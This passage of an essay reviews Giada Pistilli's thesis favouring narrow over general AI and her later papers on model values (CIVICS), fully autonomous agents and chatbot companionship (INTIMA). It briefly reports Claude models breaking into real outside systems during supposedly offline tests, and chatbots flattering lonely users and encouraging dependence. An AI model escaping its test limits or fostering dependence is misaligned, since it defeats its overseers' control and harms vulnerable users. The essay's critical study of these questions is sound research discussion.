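The rule is sensible for free text but seems too strict elsewhere. If the town hall used a general model only to sort incoming messages into twelve categories, staff could label a thousand old messages by hand, run the model on them and count the mistakes, just as they would with a narrow classifier. They still couldn't inspect the training data, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. But oversight would be feasible again, because staff would know what counts as a right answer.

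The rule also complicates Pistilli's own proposal. In a summary of her article, Pistilli suggests replacing one monolithic system with many smaller ones, each "fine-tuned" to a context. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the existing model is general, Relins and Birks, like Wang and colleagues, would still call the result general. A Catalan library's own fine-tuned model might give answers that suit Catalan readers better, which would help with monoculture, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier for the library to oversee. The old local-government chatbot, with its store of approved answers, is a much better example of what the thesis needs.

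### Harm from narrow systems

Narrow AI also has a bad record, as Relins and Birks concede, citing research on facial recognition, reoffending scores and predictive policing. A system with a narrow task can still have a great deal of influence. Under El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, even the enormous system that picks posts for a social network's users counts as specialised, provided that it only recommends content.

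Pistilli's best reply is that her claim is about oversight, and that the research on these systems is an example of such oversight. Researchers could document unequal error rates because the task stayed the same and they could count the errors. Relins and Birks also argue that narrow systems are slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough for auditors and regulators to keep up with.

The reply works, but it shows how heavily the argument relies on the word "feasibility" in the thesis's abstract. Measuring a harm doesn't stop an organisation from causing it. A police force, for example, can know the error rate of its facial recognition software and use it anyway. Narrowness makes inspection possible, but somebody still has to appoint an inspector with the power to block a system's use.

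### What the preference costs

How much people lose by preferring narrow AI depends on the task, and sometimes they lose nothing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for specialised systems on performance alone. Its main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and became much more accurate through training and design choices specific to that problem.

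El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, but they also present a statistical argument for general models. According to Stein's paradox, estimating three or more quantities together can lower the total expected error, even when the quantities are unrelated. This gives some theoretical support to training one model on many kinds of data. They answer that the combined estimate may need far more computing power. It also assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, whereas in practice a malicious user who tampers with one part could distort the whole estimate.

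For many tasks, however, no narrow system exists. The training data may not exist, or the task may be too new or too rare to justify the expense. Relins and Birks therefore recommend that a public body use a narrow tool where one is viable and otherwise record why it needs a general one. This is a version of Pistilli's claim that an official could follow.

The drawbacks of waiting have also grown since Pistilli wrote about GPT-3. By late 2026, general models could find new mathematical proofs and write them in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. A strict policy of building narrow systems first might have delayed such results. But they do little to weaken the argument about oversight, because mathematics has a definite goal and a sure way to tell whether a system has reached it, and Pistilli thinks general-purpose models lack both. Mathematicians can trust a checked proof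 without understanding the model that found it. Nobody has a similar checker for a chatbot's advice to an unhappy teenager, and a correct proof is no evidence of how the same model will handle that conversation.

### Other reasons not to pursue AGI

Someone could reject AGI as a goal without sharing Pistilli's worry about control. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal harms the research field itself. Two of the sixteen authors worked at Hugging Face, Pistilli's employer, and part of the paper's case closely resembles hers. The paper uses the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it should do and for whom.

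Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' other complaints are mostly about how researchers choose goals. People who talk about AGI appear to agree while meaning different things, and the vagueness makes experiments hard to interpret. Commercial incentives can then determine what counts as AGI. According to reporting they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather see researchers pursue many specific goals and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. If people could easily oversee an AGI, Pistilli's main reason for preferring narrow AI would disappear, but most of these complaints would remain.

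They also consider whether a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. They object that a single goal conflicts with their recommendation to have many, but this won't persuade anyone who wants a single goal. They argue more convincingly that "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that the hype would continue however carefully AGI was defined.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is much more worried about control than they are, but he and Pistilli locate the danger differently. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. Systems that lack one of the three can be acceptable "Tool AI" if engineers keep them controllable. He wants governments to prevent the full combination by capping the computing power developers may use and imposing strict liability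 on those who build the most dangerous systems.

GPT-3 is Pistilli's main example of what has gone wrong, but although it was general, it had far too little autonomy to be the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent. They also disagree about why oversight would fail. Aguirre expects superhuman systems to be too fast and capable for anyone to control, which could lead to human extinction. Pistilli thinks oversight fails much earlier, with systems far less capable than their users, because the people in charge don't know what to check for.

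Aguirre's position has the advantage of allowing general tools that many people find useful. But he relies on people to supervise those tools, and Relins and Birks give a reason to doubt that people can, because an officer who has time to read only a model's summary can't supervise the model.

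## How the ideas continue in Pistilli's later work

Since finishing the thesis, Pistilli has co-written papers on the values in language models, on AI agents and on chatbots as companions. Three of them cover the thesis's subjects without citing it, so their similarities to it may be unintentional.

### Asking models whether they agree

One paper does credit her earlier work. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) say that the study of how GPT-3 changed the values in texts it summarised inspired them to cover more cultures and add quantitative methods. They collected 699 statements in German, Italian, French, Turkish and English on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Researchers who were native or near-native speakers chose the statements, which come from governments, campaign groups, news agencies and political parties.

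The researchers count French-speaking and English-speaking Canada separately among their nine national contexts. None of the English statements comes from the United States. Topic coverage is uneven across languages. There are no German, French or Turkish statements on surrogacy, and the only English statements on immigration are eight from the UK, so comparing languages often means comparing topics as well.

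They first tested seven base models, trained only to predict text, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek. They used six wordings to ask whether a statement was accurate or true, or whether the model agreed with it, and checked whether "yes" or "no" was the more probable reply. Half the wordings were negative ("Do you disagree with the following statement?"), because models tend to agree with whatever people say to them. Most ratings were neutral, followed by agreement. Larger models disagreed more often, and disagreement was most common for the Italian statements.

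Next, they asked five chat models whether each statement was true and why. For statements not in English, they used both the original and an English translation. Command-R, one of the five, rated each reply from strong disagreement to strong agreement or marked it as a refusal. Immigration produced the most disagreement, while the models usually endorsed the statements on LGBTQI rights. There were 351 refusals: 257 from Qwen, 48 from Mistral, 21 from Llama, 17 from Gemma and 8 from Command-R.

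Pistilli and colleagues take the number of refusals as a sign that LGBTQI rights (110 refusals) and immigration (75) are the more sensitive topics. But the dataset has many more statements on some topics than on others, and the refusal rate is nearly the same for each of the four larger topics, at about 5% to 6% of replies. Only surrogacy, which had few statements, had a lower rate.

The effect of language is clearer. The models refused German statements 77 times in English translation but only 29 times in the original German, a gap that topic can't explain. But nearly three-quarters of all refusals came from Qwen, so the pattern may not hold for the other models. The most common explanation in Qwen's refusals concerned access to real-time information, which has little to do with values.

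The agreement ratings have a different problem. One statement, from the German far-right party AfD, demands an end to the "privilege" of Turkish citizens in Germany, and it is odd to ask whether a demand is true. Command-R called the statement false, Llama called it true, and Gemma called it "highly controversial and inappropriate". Llama also listed supposed privileges of Turkish citizens, so its answer may have meant that these exist rather than that Germany should end them. The researchers recognise that models can differ for reasons other than values, and urge people to read the full replies.

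To label the values in the statements, the researchers relied on human-rights documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas Pistilli and others had chosen Confucian harmony as the starting point at BigScience. Human-rights documents make the labels easier to check, but they express values as things a person is entitled to, so a statement about what grown children owe their parents would be awkward to label. The researchers also write that values are "not universal truths" and vary between cultures, a view closer to relativism than to the value pluralism they want models to respect.

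CIVICS is well suited to the thesis's second claim, that builders should keep revising their ethical frameworks, because a team could run the same statements on every new version of a model and see what had changed. The team would still have to decide what the answers should be. The dataset also doesn't include answers from people in each country, so it can't show whose values a model's answers match. Prompting a model in a country's language is a poor substitute for asking the people who live there. The researchers cite a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, in which telling a model to answer as someone of a given nationality changed its answers much more than switching language did.

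*Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) tests a different ability. The researchers built stories around statements from international opinion surveys and asked models to infer the characters' values and attitudes. A model needs this skill to help people from different cultures, but it could recognise that a character disapproves of divorce and still answer every user as if no one disapproved. Tests of recognition therefore can't replace tests like CIVICS. The CIVICS results describe models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced.

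### From purpose to control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which Pistilli wrote with Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Sasha Luccioni, is about systems that act as well as talk. The authors argue that the more control people hand over to an agent, the more risks they face. They distinguish five levels by how far a model's output determines what the program does:

1. With a simple processor, it has no effect on the program's next step, as when the program just displays a summary.
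2. With a router, it selects one of several paths, such as which department receives a complaint.
3. With a tool call, it determines how the program uses a function, such as what to look up in a database.
4. With a multi-step agent, it determines which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. With a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it.

Developers control what code the agent can use at the first four levels but not at the fifth, which gives the authors a reason to draw the line there. They need such a reason because a risk that grows from level to level doesn't by itself determine where to draw it.

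Most of the paper goes through fourteen values and considers how more autonomy would affect each.

| Value | Example of a risk | Effect of more autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Errors build on one another over several steps | More risk |
| Assistiveness | An agent makes major decisions without oversight | More benefit and more risk |
| Consistency | Nobody can predict how an agent will reach a goal | More risk |
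| Efficiency | People lose time finding and fixing errors | Mixed |
| Equity | Models repeat unfair patterns from human data | Mixed |
| Flexibility | An agent with access to a bank account empties it | More risk |
| Humanlikeness | Users become emotionally dependent | Risk at every level |
| Privacy | An agent shares intimate details from phone calls | More risk |
| Relevance | Personalised results reinforce prejudice | Mixed |
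| Safety | Steps that seem safe combine to cause harm | More risk |
| Security | Attackers hijack an agent to reach other systems | More risk |
| Sustainability | Models cause carbon emissions and use drinking water | Mixed |
| Trust | People trust a usually reliable system when it is wrong | More risk |
| Truthfulness | Agents spread tailored falsehoods | More risk |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, but this contradicts its own analysis, which says that greater autonomy might save more work and lead to new solutions to environmental problems. It would have been fairer to conclude that the harms outweigh these benefits. The paper also supports most of its judgements with examples and doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. Some of its descriptions of the top level are extreme. For example, it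 says that such an agent acts on fictional scenarios "without possibility of verification or correction", although people can often read the code an agent has written and stop it from running.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts "semi-autonomous" systems, including multi-step agents, if people can override them and developers can verify that they stay within their limits. It also says that if anyone develops AGI, people should keep some control over it. The thesis gives narrow AI priority over general AI, whereas the paper would accept a general system on that condition. The two positions are compatible, but the emphasis has shifted from a system's purpose to who can stop it.

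In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality and autonomy as different dimensions of an agent. A smart thermostat, for example, has a narrow purpose but acts without human approval. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which Pistilli co-wrote, also takes its main historical example from a system with a narrow purpose. In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The computers' clear purpose was no protection, and it mattered more that they couldn't launch anything themselves.

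### Which agents count as fully autonomous

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy in two ways. In its table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. The introduction adds that the agent must do this beyond predefined constraints. By the first definition, an ordinary coding assistant that writes a script and tests it on a sealed-off computer would be fully autonomous, and companies should not have built it. By the second, the assistant would be acceptable, and the proposal would cover far fewer systems. The second definition is more sensible, but it depends on whether an agent exceeds its constraints, not just on whether it can write code.

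Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from a system's capability, so a developer could make a very capable coding agent wait for approval at each step. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes regulating how many actions in a row an agent may take by itself. That would cover an agent that made a thousand bank transfers with an existing tool without writing any code, but it would do less about an agent that needed only one step to cause a disaster.

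*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses another sense of full autonomy, an AI's freedom to set or change its own objectives. When values conflict, an agent might need to adjust its priorities, but only within limits. The paper raises the possibility that people should make some of these trade-offs even if an agent could. This fits Pistilli's pluralism, since anyone who loses out, like the pupil at the school gate, may want a person to explain and reconsider the decision.

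*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply to the agents paper. They accept its concerns but defend agents that act within the authority a user has given them. They argue that people who are entitled to use a website should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it for them. The agent could compare prices or challenge unfair charges, which would give ordinary people the kind of help the wealthy get from lawyers and assistants. Websites, they say, should restrict such agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means.

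The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Pistilli and her co-authors also allow agents that carry out many steps within limits. But delegated authority is a better answer to a website that wants to block agents than to a user who worries about what her agent might do. A customer is entitled to spend all her savings, so an agent with her full authority could spend them all without exceeding her rights. To prevent that, she would also need to set a spending limit, and the agent would have to obey it.

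Limits can also fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. This supports the agents paper's call for ways to verify that limits work, whatever an agent's nominal level of autonomy.

Two of Pistilli's co-authors have since raised a problem with relying on human control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention. Developers start to assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they lose the skill they would need to take over when something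 goes wrong.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) complicates this picture by citing evidence from Anthropic that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This may be better supervision than repeatedly clicking "approve" if people interrupt at the right moments, but the number of interruptions doesn't establish that they do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in deliberate pauses and that organisations rotate overseers and help them keep their skills. Without such measures, a person could be formally in charge of a multi-step agent but have little real control over it, so banning the fifth level alone would not be enough.

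### Chatbots as companions

The agents paper lists companionship as a possible benefit of humanlike systems and dependence as a risk. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) test how chatbots respond to people who want companionship. They searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts containing "companion" and selected 53 detailed accounts from 698 posts. From these, they listed behaviours such as naming the chatbot, using it as a therapist or preferring it to people.

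The researchers sorted the behaviours into four categories: assistant traits, emotional investment, user vulnerabilities, and relationship and intimacy. Three language models then wrote sample user messages for each of 31 behaviours, and the researchers removed four poor ones, leaving 368 prompts. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered every prompt once, and another model, Qwen-3, rated the replies.

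Qwen-3 checked for four traits that encourage companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, humanlike expressions of feeling, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the AI is better than human company. It also checked for four that maintain a boundary: directing the user to other people, stating that a chatbot can't replace a professional, mentioning its limits as a program, and declining a humanlike role.

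All four models encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. When a user suggested giving it a name, Gemma-3 replied, "I think that's lovely". Claude was the most likely to decline a humanlike role when prompts concerned relationships and intimacy. But when users revealed a vulnerability, such as grief or loneliness, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini, like Phi-4, set more. All four rarely suggested that the AI was better than human company.

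Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users become more vulnerable. That conclusion fits Claude better than o3-mini. More boundaries also may not always be better. Someone who has just lost a parent may not want a chatbot to start by explaining that it has no feelings, and might be more willing to call a friend after a few kind words. The researchers agree that emotional support matters as well as boundaries, but their ratings don't show how to balance the two.

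The study has practical limits too. Longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits, so a model that writes more could score higher on both sides. More importantly, people become attached to a chatbot over weeks or months, and a single reply can't show whether that happens. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same measures to a series of personal disclosures and uses three judges instead of one. All three judges' ratings differed from one another in only about 1.57% of cases. This suggests the ratings are fairly reliable, but it doesn't show how the replies affect people.

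INTIMA is still relevant to the thesis's argument about purpose. None of the four models is a dedicated companion, but all of them encouraged companionship. Kaffee and colleagues say this arises naturally from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They didn't compare the models before and after that training, so the cause remains uncertain. But a developer who offers a model for almost any conversation has to expect that lonely people will use it, and has to decide what it should tell them. The French town hall's old chatbot drew its replies from a store of answers, so it could hardly have expressed affection for a resident unless an official had added a reply that did so.

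### At Mistral AI

After nearly four years at Hugging Face, Pistilli moved to the science team at Mistral AI, a French company that builds general-purpose models. She says she works on model behaviour and on cultural and multilingual alignment, which broadly means making a model behave well for people of different cultures and languages.

Mistral AI's advertisement for a *Model Behavior Architect*, a job in the same area, gives an idea of what such work involves. The successful applicant will define and measure good behaviour "across languages, not just in English", including whether a model keeps to the right language, sounds natural, suits the culture and performs equally well everywhere. The advertisement doesn't mention Pistilli, and her own duties may differ.

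Pistilli's new job is close to the subject of CIVICS, which tested a Mistral model among others, and she is again a philosopher working among engineers. The job fits less easily with her thesis's preference for narrow AI, a tension she doesn't discuss when she describes her work. But a person can consistently want narrow systems to come first and existing general ones to behave better. With CIVICS, she and her colleagues could report that models refused to respond to a statement in English but answered it in German. A team inside the company can change the model, but it first has to decide which response was right.
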